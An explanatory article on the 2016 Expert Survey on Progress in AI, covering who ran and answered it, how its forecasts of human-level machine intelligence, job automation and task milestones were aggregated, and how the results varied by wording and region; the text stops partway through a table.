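# The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI and How Its Forecasts Turned Out

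## What was the 2016 survey, and why was it run?

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI was a questionnaire that 352 machine learning researchers answered between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They estimated when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, when machines could take over four named occupations, and when machines would outperform people at every task. They also estimated how likely that last development was to turn out well for humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, published by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues in May 2017, reported the main results, including a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The survey's ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, so many can now be checked against what happened.

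Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey for AI Impacts, a very small research project in Berkeley, California, that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. They worked with Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, political scientists at Yale, and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. (The questionnaire itself lists Zhang at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.) The project had little money. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The two grants paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *AI Impacts* (2017), adds $32,000 of general support for 2016. The paper acknowledges all three funders and credits the Oxford philosopher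 Nick Bostrom with inspiring the work. The funders already took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, which is more relevant to the survey's questions about risk than to its forecasts about everyday tasks such as laundry.

The reason for running such a survey, according to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023), was that people were already basing decisions on guesses about AI's timing. The summary adds that very little research had examined when human-level AI would come. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, reports Grace's view that AI's course is partly predictable, and that society could prepare better if researchers understood how quickly it progresses. Asking experts was one easy way to start, though Grace later told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, that researchers' direct guesses about human-level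 AI are only a little evidence.

Publication took two years. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, explained that the authors had held the results back because they feared journals would no longer consider them newsworthy, until they learned that some journals accept work already posted as a preprint. They posted the preprint in May 2017 and revised it on 3 May 2018, three days after the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* accepted the paper. The journal version, *When will AI exceed human performance?* (2018), appeared on 31 July in volume 62 as a "Viewpoint" in a special track on AI and society. It includes only part of the data, which Grace was working with in a spreadsheet of 344 columns. AI Impacts' web page *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is more complete, with median answers for every milestone and several blocks of questions that the paper leaves out.

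### AI in the spring of 2016

Seven weeks before the survey opened, AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. On 30 March, Grace (2016) asked readers to suggest tasks that AI could not yet do, and noted that beating a top Go player would have been a good example "until recently". Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was the leading method for image recognition. It also had clear limits, and the survey questions included some of them as context. Deep networks often needed hundreds of labelled pictures to learn a new kind of object. DeepMind's best-known Atari program outscored professional game testers on 47% of the games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. In robotics, a notable recent result was a machine that joined single large LEGO pieces.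 Large language models did not exist yet, and the transformer, the network design they use, was still a year away. No program could write a passable school essay in answer to a typed question.

### What earlier surveys had asked

Researchers had been polling one another about human-level AI since 1972, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, asked 67 computer scientists when it would arrive. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists a dozen such polls, most of them small and many taken at meetings of enthusiasts. The results depended a good deal on who was asked. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or machines with broad human-like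 ability, 21 people gave a median of 2040 for a machine that could pass as human in conversation.

The direct predecessor of the 2016 survey was a short Oxford questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They got 170 responses from 549 invitations. Respondents' median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These medians exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did at the 90% level.

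Two thirds of the 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences that one or both authors had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy of AI and the other on AGI. Only 55 came from the two groups that represented the technical mainstream, a Greek professional association and a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. This imbalance mattered less for the dates than for the question of harm. Both technical groups had a median of 2050 for even odds, ten years later than the whole sample. The AGI group gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while the most cited researchers gave it 8%. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased.

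Grace and her colleagues surveyed mainstream researchers directly, by writing to people who had published papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Scott Alexander welcomed the change on his blog Slate Star Codex in June 2017 and judged the new sample a fairly good cross-section of the field.

### A stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence

Under Müller and Bostrom's definition, a machine had high-level intelligence if it could do the work of "most human professions" and do it "at least as well" as a typical person. One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work.

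Grace said the main worry was that earlier respondents had taken "human-level" AI to mean a fairly low level of performance. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Grace described people who expected such an AI to be unable to do AI research, because the average human can't. The older wording also left out cost, though a machine that does a person's work for a billion dollars an hour is very different from one that does it for a wage, and it was often unclear whether physical work counted. The team spent about half a day on the definition.

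The 2016 survey kept the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but made its definition stricter. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier definition used "most" and "at least as well", and didn't mention cost. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would adopt them. Because the definition uses the plural "machines", a thousand specialised systems would count if together they covered every task. It was still unclear how skilled the "human workers" were meant to be. Grace recalled the standard in 2018 as the best human at each task, but a respondent could reasonably have pictured an ordinary worker.

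Much of the rest of the wording closely followed Müller and Bostrom's 2013 survey, including the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". This makes the two surveys easier to compare, but they defined the milestone differently, so a later date in 2016 than in 2013 doesn't prove that researchers had grown more pessimistic about AI.

### The questionnaire

The survey was meant to take about 12 minutes, not long enough to answer every question, so each person received a random selection. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI) preserves the wording and the order of the seven parts.

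| Part | Subject | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HLMI, or jobs | When HLMI will exist; or when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then all workers |
| 2 | After-effects: speed | Whether technological progress would accelerate sharply within two or thirty years of HLMI |
| 3 | After-effects: good or bad | The chances of five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad |
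| 4 | Inputs to progress | How much slower the past decade would have been with, say, half the researchers; some people instead assessed their own subfield or their disagreements with colleagues |
| 5 | Milestones | When particular tasks will become feasible |
| 6 | Safety | An argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about misaligned goals, or the priority society should give to AI safety research |
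| 7 | Demographics | Field, workplace, and how much thought the person had given to these subjects before |

The jobs questions end with full automation of labor, a concept close to HLMI. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. AI Impacts points out that full automation cannot logically come after HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do every job made up of those tasks.

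A milestone is one of the 32 narrow tasks in part 5, of which each respondent saw four. The milestones were meant to be concrete achievements spread across the subfields of AI and across time, some nearly done already and some very hard, and close enough to existing projects that a researcher could think about them clearly. Grace believed that most had never been forecast before. The list changed between the March appeal for ideas and the final version. Grace had first proposed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, but the survey used the Putnam competition, a harder contest for undergraduates. A race over rough terrain became a race on city streets. The milestone for the video game StarCraft no longer included a proposed cap on the machine's moves per second, but it now required the machine to play from video of the screen. Some readers'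 suggestions also seem to have been used. One commenter asked for speech that a trained ear could not tell from a voice actor's, another asked for a bestselling novel, and the final list has close equivalents of both.

The milestones are easier than the jobs they resemble, partly because they set no limit on cost. A robot that folded shirts as well and as fast as a shop employee would meet the laundry milestone even at a thousand dollars a shirt, which would be too expensive to replace the employee. Proving publishable theorems is also only part of a mathematician's job.

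For the questions about jobs, HLMI and milestones, the researchers split respondents between two framings to see how much the phrasing alone would change the answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that, for example, a robot could fold laundry that well. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated the chance that a robot could do so within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI, a typing error changed the 50 to 40.) A perfectly consistent forecaster's answers would fit the same probability curve under either framing.

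### What "feasible" means for judging the forecasts

Respondents predicted when each milestone would become feasible, not when anyone would actually build the system. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it in under a year if it chose to. This was a sensible question for researchers, who know more about techniques than about company budgets, but it makes the forecasts awkward to check.

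If a robot assembles any LEGO set from its instructions in March 2024, the task was feasible by then. It was probably feasible somewhat earlier, because a laboratory that took eight months to build the robot was already able to do so when it started. The lack of such a robot is much weaker evidence that the task is infeasible, since laboratories with enough money may have seen no reason to build one.

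The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence that a milestone was infeasible if people tried hard to reach it. Companies stood to earn a great deal from software that transcribes speech in a noisy room, so a decade of failure would have been strong evidence that the task was still infeasible. Angry Birds, another milestone, has its own competition for computer programs, and repeated human victories in it would also be some evidence. But one milestone requires beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's case, and few laboratories had any reason to accept that limit once AlphaGo had won without it. Marking every unachieved milestone as infeasible will therefore produce some errors, all of which make AI look less capable than it was and make respondents who expected a task early look more mistaken than they were.

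A demonstration also has to match the task as worded in the survey. If a StarCraft program beats everyone by reading the positions of units directly from the game's software, that doesn't show that a machine could do the same from video of the screen.

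## Who answered, and how were their answers combined?

Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at either of two 2015 conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then called NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) responded. Choosing people by publication avoided having to judge who was eminent enough to ask, but it also let in every co-author, including doctoral students with a single paper. According to *When will AI exceed human performance?*, the median respondent was six years into their career. Some 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry; a few worked in both. The milestone questions were about what the best-funded laboratories could do, so most respondents were judging the abilities of laboratories where they did not work.

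The invitation did not mention human-level AI. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, recalled that the email probably just proposed some questions about "progress in the field" and offered money. The offer was $250 to every tenth person, an average of $25 each for about 12 minutes. The researchers kept the invitation vague because people with strong views on AI's future may be more willing to answer questions about it. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey gives some reason for that worry. They told the people they invited that the results would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the group most likely to respond was the attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that 64% of those attendees responded, against 31% of everyone invited.

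A vague invitation can't stop people from dropping out once they open the survey and see its topic. The definition of HLMI came right after the consent page, and anyone it annoyed or bored could leave. Grace reports that three quarters of those who agreed to take part reached the question about good and bad outcomes, which 355 people answered. That implies about 470 people started. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran a follow-up survey in 2019, count 472 people who completed some part of the 2016 survey. So over a hundred people left after finding out what the survey was about, though some of them may have run out of time. The 2017 paper doesn't explain why its count of 352 respondents differs from Grace's 355 answers or from the 406 respondents in its own demographic comparison. The differences probably come from different ways of counting half-finished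 questionnaires.

The milestone forecasts come from far fewer people. Each respondent saw only four milestones, so the number of people who considered each one ranged from 24 (for StarCraft) to 52 (for working out the physical laws of a virtual world). About half of each group saw each framing. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, one image-sorting milestone had ten usable answers.

With so few answers, chance can shift a median considerably. Nineteen people gave their probability that AI outperforming professional game testers on every Atari game would be feasible within ten years. The simple median was 50%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 20% to 85%. With 19 answers, that range is also roughly a 95% confidence interval for the median of the whole population, so a different sample of researchers could easily have given a median of 30% or 70%. Small differences in data handling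 matter too. For StarCraft, AI Impacts gives a median chance of 70% within ten years, while Zhang and colleagues, using the same survey, give 55% from 12 people. Neither explains the difference, but including or dropping a couple of answers could cause it.

### Did the respondents represent the field?

The 2017 preprint describes its sample as larger and more representative than that of any earlier study. To test how representative it was, the researchers looked up 406 respondents and 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ.

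| | Respondents | Non-respondents | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 2,740 | 4,528 | 0.011 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.28 |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.31 |

The people who answered the survey were more junior than those who didn't, and the gap in experience would almost never arise by chance. Non-respondents also had 65% more citations on average, and women were almost twice as common among them. A few famous names don't explain the gap in citations, because it is just as clear when the researchers compare logarithms, which reduce the influence of very high counts. *When will AI exceed human performance?* calls the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin small, which is fair for country of origin but generous for the rest.

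The better defence is that these traits seem to have had little to do with the forecasts. The researchers ran a regression on respondents' dates for HLMI and found no detectable effect of citations, experience or gender. The p-values in the table imply that the two groups differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in both citations and experience. Even if the true effect of experience were at the far end of the regression's margin of error, correcting for a gap of that size would move a 40-year forecast by only about four years. Only the region where a person had studied was clearly associated with different dates, and the two groups were similar in where they had studied.

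Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they surveyed authors from the 2018 conferences. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 (20%) responded. Doctoral students made up 33% of respondents and 20% of a sample of non-respondents, and the gap in log citations between the two groups was almost exactly the same as in 2016. Senior researchers seem less willing to answer emails like these, regardless of who sends them.

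None of this shows whether the people who ignored the invitation had different opinions about AI. Grace acknowledges that nearly four times as many people didn't answer as did, and that nobody knows what they thought. Among respondents, 39% said they had given the timing of HLMI "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought. There is no such figure for the others, and interest in the subject might affect both whether people answer and what they say. If exactly half of the 352 respondents held some view, its share among all 1,634 authors could in principle be anything from 11% to 89%. The true share is very unlikely to be near either end, but that is a judgement about how people decide whether to answer surveys, and the data can't confirm it.

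So it is reasonable to call the survey more representative than earlier ones, most of which had polled small or self-selected groups. It is plausible that its answers also represent the opinions of machine learning researchers in general, but this is untested.

### Experts outside machine learning

Authors at NIPS and ICML are also only part of the AI research community. People who work on robotics, planning or logic might see the obstacles differently. Grace and her colleagues relied on Walsh's survey to address this concern. In January and February 2017, Walsh got answers from 200 authors at two general AI conferences and from 101 robotics experts, some of them Fellows of the engineering society IEEE. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists. Grace and her colleagues compared these dates with 2057, the simple median in their own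 survey under the fixed-probabilities framing, and concluded that machine learning researchers' forecasts were not unusual.

The dates are close, but the questions differed more than the paper suggests when it calls them almost identical. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's older definition, which is much easier to meet, so people with the same views about AI should have given an earlier date in Walsh's survey than in Grace's. Walsh's experts gave a slightly later one. Taken at face value, this means that experts outside machine learning expected slower progress than the 2016 respondents did.

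Some of that difference may come from how Walsh designed his questionnaire. Before the HLMI question, his respondents had to classify 70 occupations, from the most automatable to the least, as at risk or not at risk. In the 2016 survey, people who had first considered particular occupations also gave much later dates. Walsh's respondents also had to choose from fixed dates, with none between 2050 and 2075, so 2061 and 2065 are both interpolations. Walsh doesn't report how many experts ignored the request to take part.

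Walsh also describes a poll of the kind of senior researcher the 2016 survey tended to miss. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and got 80 replies. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning a mind much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. None of those who replied expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% later than that, and 25% said never. Superintelligence is harder to reach than HLMI, so the poll doesn't show whether senior people were more sceptical, but it gives some reason to think that including more of them in the survey would not have produced earlier dates.

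### From three answers to one forecast

Each respondent gave three numbers for each question, either dates or probabilities depending on the framing. To combine both kinds of answers, the researchers turned each person's three numbers into a cumulative distribution function, a curve that gives the probability that the event will have happened by any given future date.

The researchers used curves from the gamma family. A gamma distribution describes a waiting time that can't be negative, and it has two adjustable parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability of the event happening at around time t is proportional to

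t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ).

The scale θ stretches or compresses the curve in time. The shape k determines how the probability builds up. With k = 1 the chance per year is constant, and with a larger k the event is unlikely at first and then arrives within a fairly narrow window. A computer fitted each respondent's curve by least squares, finding the k and θ that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Two parameters usually can't match three points exactly. For example, if someone put the 10%, 50% and 90% points at 5, 10 and 15 years, the best gamma curve gives about 7%, 52% and 87% at those dates.

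The method handles some answers badly. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who believes an event may never happen. At least one person gave a bestselling novel by a machine a 0% chance after 50 years. The computer had to choose among all the curves that stay near 0% for those 50 years, which fit that answer equally well.

The researchers then combined the respondents' curves into an aggregate forecast by taking the mean of all their probabilities for each future year. They pooled the two framings because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. The forecast's headline date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. The paper labels such dates "median", which has misled some readers. AI Impacts explains that the word refers to the midpoint of the averaged curve, not to the middle respondent's answer,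 which is the simple median.

The researchers used bootstrapping to show how much the result depended on who happened to answer. They drew a new sample of respondents at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average curve. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range that contained 95% of the results for each year. They kept each person's three answers together because those answers are not independent. These intervals measure chance variation in the sample of people willing to respond. They don't account for the opinions of people who ignored the email, or for the possibility that the whole field was wrong. The bars in the paper's well-known timeline of milestones instead show how unsure the respondents were, running from the date when the averaged curve reaches 25% to the date when it reaches 75%.

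The first preprint contains an error that can still mislead readers. Three rows are mislabeled in its table of job forecasts by region, so surgeons appear to be automatable within 10 to 20 years and truck drivers only after 31 to 46 years. The abstract gives 2027 for truck drivers and 2053 for surgeons. The table's figures make sense if the truck drivers' numbers were listed under retail salespeople, the salespeople's under surgeons and the surgeons' under truck drivers. The researchers corrected the table in the revised version.

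### What averaging does to a disagreement

A case with just two people shows how the method behaves. Suppose that both think the event is equally likely to happen in any year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Anna puts even odds at 10 years and Ben at 100 years. After t years, Anna's probability is 1 − 2^(−t/10) and Ben's is 1 − 2^(−t/100). The average of the two reaches 50% when

2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1,

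which happens at about 26 years. By then Anna's probability is 84% and Ben's is 16%.

The halfway point between 10 and 100 is 55, so averaging the probabilities has produced a date much closer to Anna's. Anna's curve climbs quickly while Ben's has barely started, so the average reaches 50% with only a small contribution from Ben's. The averaged curve is also very spread out. It reaches 10% after 3 years, almost entirely because of Anna's forecast, and 90% only after 232 years, because of Ben's. This spread fairly represents the state of opinion if either of them might be right.

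The main alternative is to combine the curves' parameters. Zhang and her co-authors, who included Allan Dafoe from the 2016 team, fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers as before. They then took the median shape and the median scale separately, and drew one curve from those two numbers. For Anna and Ben, whose curves have the same shape, this gives a curve that reaches 10% after 8 years, 50% after 55 and 90% after 183. It is steeper than the average of their two curves, and it implies more certainty than their disagreement would justify.

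With more than two people, extreme answers have little effect on a median, and the survey had some very extreme ones. Among 27 people who answered the HLMI question under the fixed-probabilities framing in both 2016 and 2019, the median 2016 answer for a 50% chance was 47 years and the mean was 453. Zhang and colleagues give the median's resistance to outliers as one reason for changing the method. They also say the median is simpler to compute and cite research in which it produced more accurate forecasts. The change departed from their preregistered analysis plan, so they also reported results from the older method.

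### The same answers, different dates

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the 2016 answers as well as to those from their own survey. The table compares some of the results, in years from 2016, with the published aggregate forecasts and with the simple medians under the fixed-probabilities framing.

| Even odds of | Simple median | Aggregate forecast | Median parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
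| HLMI | 40 | 45 | 42 (2058) |
| Beating the best people at Angry Birds | 4 | 3 | 4 (2020) |
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 3 | 3.6 | 5 (mid-2021) |
| Beating testers at all Atari games | 10 | 8.8 | 17 (late 2033) |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 33 | 43 (2059) |

The choice of method hardly changes the year when the forecast chance of HLMI reaches 50%. It matters much more for the early years, which can already be checked. The aggregate forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, nine years after the survey. Using median parameters gives only a 2% chance by 2025 and moves the 10% point to 2032. The two methods therefore give different impressions of how seriously researchers in 2016 took the possibility of fast progress, even though both use the same answers.

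The Atari milestone shows the largest relative difference. The simple median was 10 years, and people who saw the fixed-years framing gave a median chance of 50% after ten years. The aggregate forecast of 8.8 years, or early 2025, is close to both, but late 2033 is not. At least three quarters of the 18 people who named an even-odds date chose an earlier one, and three quarters of the fixed-years group thought the task at least 50% likely within 20 years.

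The error may have come from taking the median shape and the median scale separately, because very different pairs of shape and scale can give the same date. A curve with shape 1 and scale 16 reaches 50% after about 11 years, and so does a curve with shape 4 and scale 3. If only two people answered and these were their curves, the median shape would be 2.5 and the median scale 9.5, and a curve with those parameters reaches 50% after about 21 years. Averaging their probabilities instead would have kept the joint forecast at 11 years. The Atari data could produce this problem because the fixed-probabilities answers rise steeply from 5 to 15 years, while the fixed-years answers climb slowly over half a century.

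The difference affects how accurate the forecasters appear. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, though whether that is right depends on the wording of the task. Measured from that date, the aggregate forecast was about five years too late and the reanalysed one more than thirteen. For single milestones, the simple medians and the aggregate forecast are a better basis for judging the respondents because they stay closer to the answers people gave.

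## When did respondents expect machines to outperform people?

The aggregate forecast in *When will AI exceed human performance?* gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). It gave full automation of labor a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138). Different people answered the two questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), a paper on AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 repeats of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues count 259 responses about HLMI and 97 about full automation, before the removal of unusable answers. Full automation can't logically come after HLMI, so the 77-year gap between the two 50% dates mostly reflects how the researchers asked the questions.

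### What "45 years" means

The 45-year figure is the point at which the average of all respondents' probabilities for HLMI reaches 50%, so it is possible that no respondent gave that answer. The average would be the same if everyone thought HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, or if half were sure it would arrive by then and half were sure it would not.

The 2016 respondents were somewhere in between, but they disagreed a lot. The paper plots a random subset of the individual curves, and Slate Star Codex pointed out that several reach almost 100% by 2035 while others are still at 20% or less in 2100. Each curve is fitted to only three answers, so its height in a given year is a rough estimate, but the disagreement is still clear.

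Individual respondents were also unsure. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 15, 40 and 100 years away. The averaged curve combines this uncertainty with disagreement between respondents, and its shape doesn't show how much comes from each.

The average forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, but most respondents thought HLMI that soon was very unlikely and a few thought it quite likely. The minority who gave much higher probabilities raised the average. (Nine people who say 1% and one who says 91% have an average of 10%.) Respondents who saw the fixed-years framing gave a median chance of 1% for the first ten years, and in the other group the median date for a 10% chance was 15 years away. Slate Star Codex misread the 10% figure as meaning that half of experts saw at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years.

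Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, even if they expected a devastating war this century. Without this assumption, the forecast would presumably have been somewhat later.

Zhang and colleagues asked some of the 2016 respondents the HLMI question again in 2019 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, although only about three years had passed. The change was not statistically significant in so small a sample, and it appeared mainly under the fixed-years framing, so it is weak evidence that researchers had come to expect HLMI later.

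### Truck drivers first, AI researchers last

The paper's abstract reports a 50% chance that machines would outperform truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. It gives no date for AI researchers, but a table in the appendix breaks down all the forecasts by where respondents took their first degree. AI Impacts published the simple medians of the forecasts.

| | Europe (years to even odds) | North America | Asia | Simple median, fixed probabilities | Median chance within ten years, fixed years |
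|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 10 | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 30% |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 | 30 | 5% |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 | 50 | 0% |
| Full automation | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 | 90 | 0% |

Respondents did not predict that truck drivers would be out of work by the forecast date, which is now about a year away. The regional figures are also based on very few people. Each regional column represents about 25 to 30 people, if the 97 who answered the jobs questions had the same backgrounds as the whole sample.

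The forecasts for automating AI researchers' work show how misleading a single date can be. The simple median was 50 years, but the regional aggregates range from 80 to 124 years. The aggregates are longer because they include respondents who saw the fixed-years framing, whose low probabilities keep the average down for a very long time. Their median chance of automating AI research was 1% after 20 years and 10% after 50.

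Slate Star Codex suggested that AI researchers ranked their own job as the hardest to automate because they know every awkward part of it from daily experience, whereas they may picture writing a bestseller as little more than being good with words. The 2016 answers are not a proper test of this explanation because respondents compared AI research with only three other jobs, two of which need much less training.

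Answers from the 2023 survey give the idea some support. Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that people named, in their own words, as likely to be among the last automated. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. People in computing favoured their own kind of work, but most named something else. The forecasts for truck drivers, salespeople and surgeons were later in 2023 than in 2016, while the forecast for AI researchers was earlier.

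### The gap between Asia and North America

The largest difference between groups of respondents was regional. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and within 74 years for those who took it in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). The groups were reasonably large for this survey, with 68 people from Asia (36 of them from China) and 64 from North America (53 from the United States).

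"Region" means the location of a person's undergraduate university, which the researchers used as a stand-in for country of origin. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad to study or work, so the results don't compare laboratories in Beijing with laboratories in California. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can misclassify up to 20% of people. Such errors usually make differences between groups look smaller, so if forecasts depend on origin, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

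North American respondents put HLMI nearly three times as far away as Asian respondents with the same gender, citations, seniority and question framing. This estimate comes from the 2016 team's regression on the logarithm of the number of years until each person gave even odds of HLMI. The coefficient for North America, compared with Asia, was 1.05, which is a ratio of about 2.9 (e^1.05). The standard error of 0.21 gives a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 4.3 times. Europeans put HLMI about 1.7 times as far away as Asians. Seniority and citations had no detectable effect, so they can't explain the gap.

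Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2019, using a slightly easier definition of human-level AI. They could also control for respondents' workplace, citations, familiarity with AI safety and expectations about whether the technology would be good for humanity, but doing so barely changed the coefficient for Asia (from −0.47 to −0.50). The paper describes this gap as timelines 49% shorter than North Americans', but converting from the logarithmic scale gives about 38%. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they tested, though the much stronger 2016 result would easily remain significant after such a correction.

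The job forecasts are evidence against another possible explanation, that people educated in Asia simply give smaller numbers when asked about the future. Asian and North American forecasts for truck drivers differed by less than five months, and Europeans expected the automation of AI research 29 years sooner than Asians did.

The gap appeared again in the larger samples of 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the 624 respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 44-year gap, because the comparison group was no longer just North America and the forecast for the whole sample had fallen to 24 years. The direction of the difference seems well established, but its cause is unclear. It might come from public attitudes to technology in the countries where people grew up, or from different readings of "every task", though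 none of these regressions tested either idea.

The headline forecast of 45 years therefore depends partly on who publishes at machine learning conferences. A sample with fewer people from China and India would have produced a later date, even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Most thought they were close to the typical view

The survey asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. More than half chose "not much", according to Grace, who took this as a sign that researchers didn't realise how much their predictions varied.

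Most respondents could be close to the typical view, and so right to say "not much", if a few had extreme opinions and everyone else clustered together. The regional results make that unlikely, because two of the largest groups in the sample had forecast dates 44 years apart. Some respondents may have reasonably chosen "not much" because their own uncertainty was wide enough to include most other opinions. Others probably assumed that their colleagues thought as they did. In 2023, 44% chose "not much", 46% chose "a moderate amount" and 10% chose "a lot".

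### What respondents thought drives progress

Any forecast of AI's timing depends on which inputs progress requires and how much of them will be available. The survey asked people how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade if one input had grown more slowly. Each person who got these questions saw three of the five versions.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median loss of progress | Answers |
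|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

Of the inputs to AI progress, respondents thought the number of researchers mattered least. If halving that number reduces progress by 30%, and the same relationship holds at other scales, then progress grows roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, and doubling it would speed up progress by only about 43%. Respondents thought slower growth in computing would have mattered more. The median respondent thought progress would have been halved if, by the end of the decade, a dollar had bought only a quarter as much computing as it really did.

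The losses add up to 210%, which is possible because the inputs depend on one another. Funding pays for both researchers and computers, and a large dataset is little use without the hardware to train a model on it. The answer about algorithms is the least informative of the five, since better algorithms are a large part of what people mean by progress in AI.

These medians are rough because they come from about 60 to 70 people each, and the questions included worked examples ("write '20'") that may have influenced the answers. When the 2023 survey used similar questions, Grace and colleagues received so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspected some people had misunderstood. An answer of 100% would mean that AI would not have advanced at all with half the funding. Still, the 2016 answers suggest that respondents' dates for HLMI depended heavily on how fast they expected hardware and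 investment to grow, and the survey didn't ask about those expectations.

Most respondents thought progress was speeding up. The survey asked whether their own area of AI had advanced faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. *When will AI exceed human performance?* puts the share choosing the second half at 67% in the text and 65% in a table, with 10% or 11% choosing the first half. The paper presents this as acceleration in machine learning as a whole, but the median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2013 to 2016 with the three years before. People also tend to move into areas that are doing well, which would make acceleration look more common than it was. Smaller majorities reported acceleration in later surveys, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023.

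## Why did the dates change with the wording of the question?

Grace and her colleagues expected the wording to matter, so they asked about human-level AI in several ways. They gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave others fixed years and asked for probabilities. They also asked most respondents about machines that could do every task, and a smaller group about machines that could do every job. Both changes moved the answers by decades, according to simple medians from AI Impacts.

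| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
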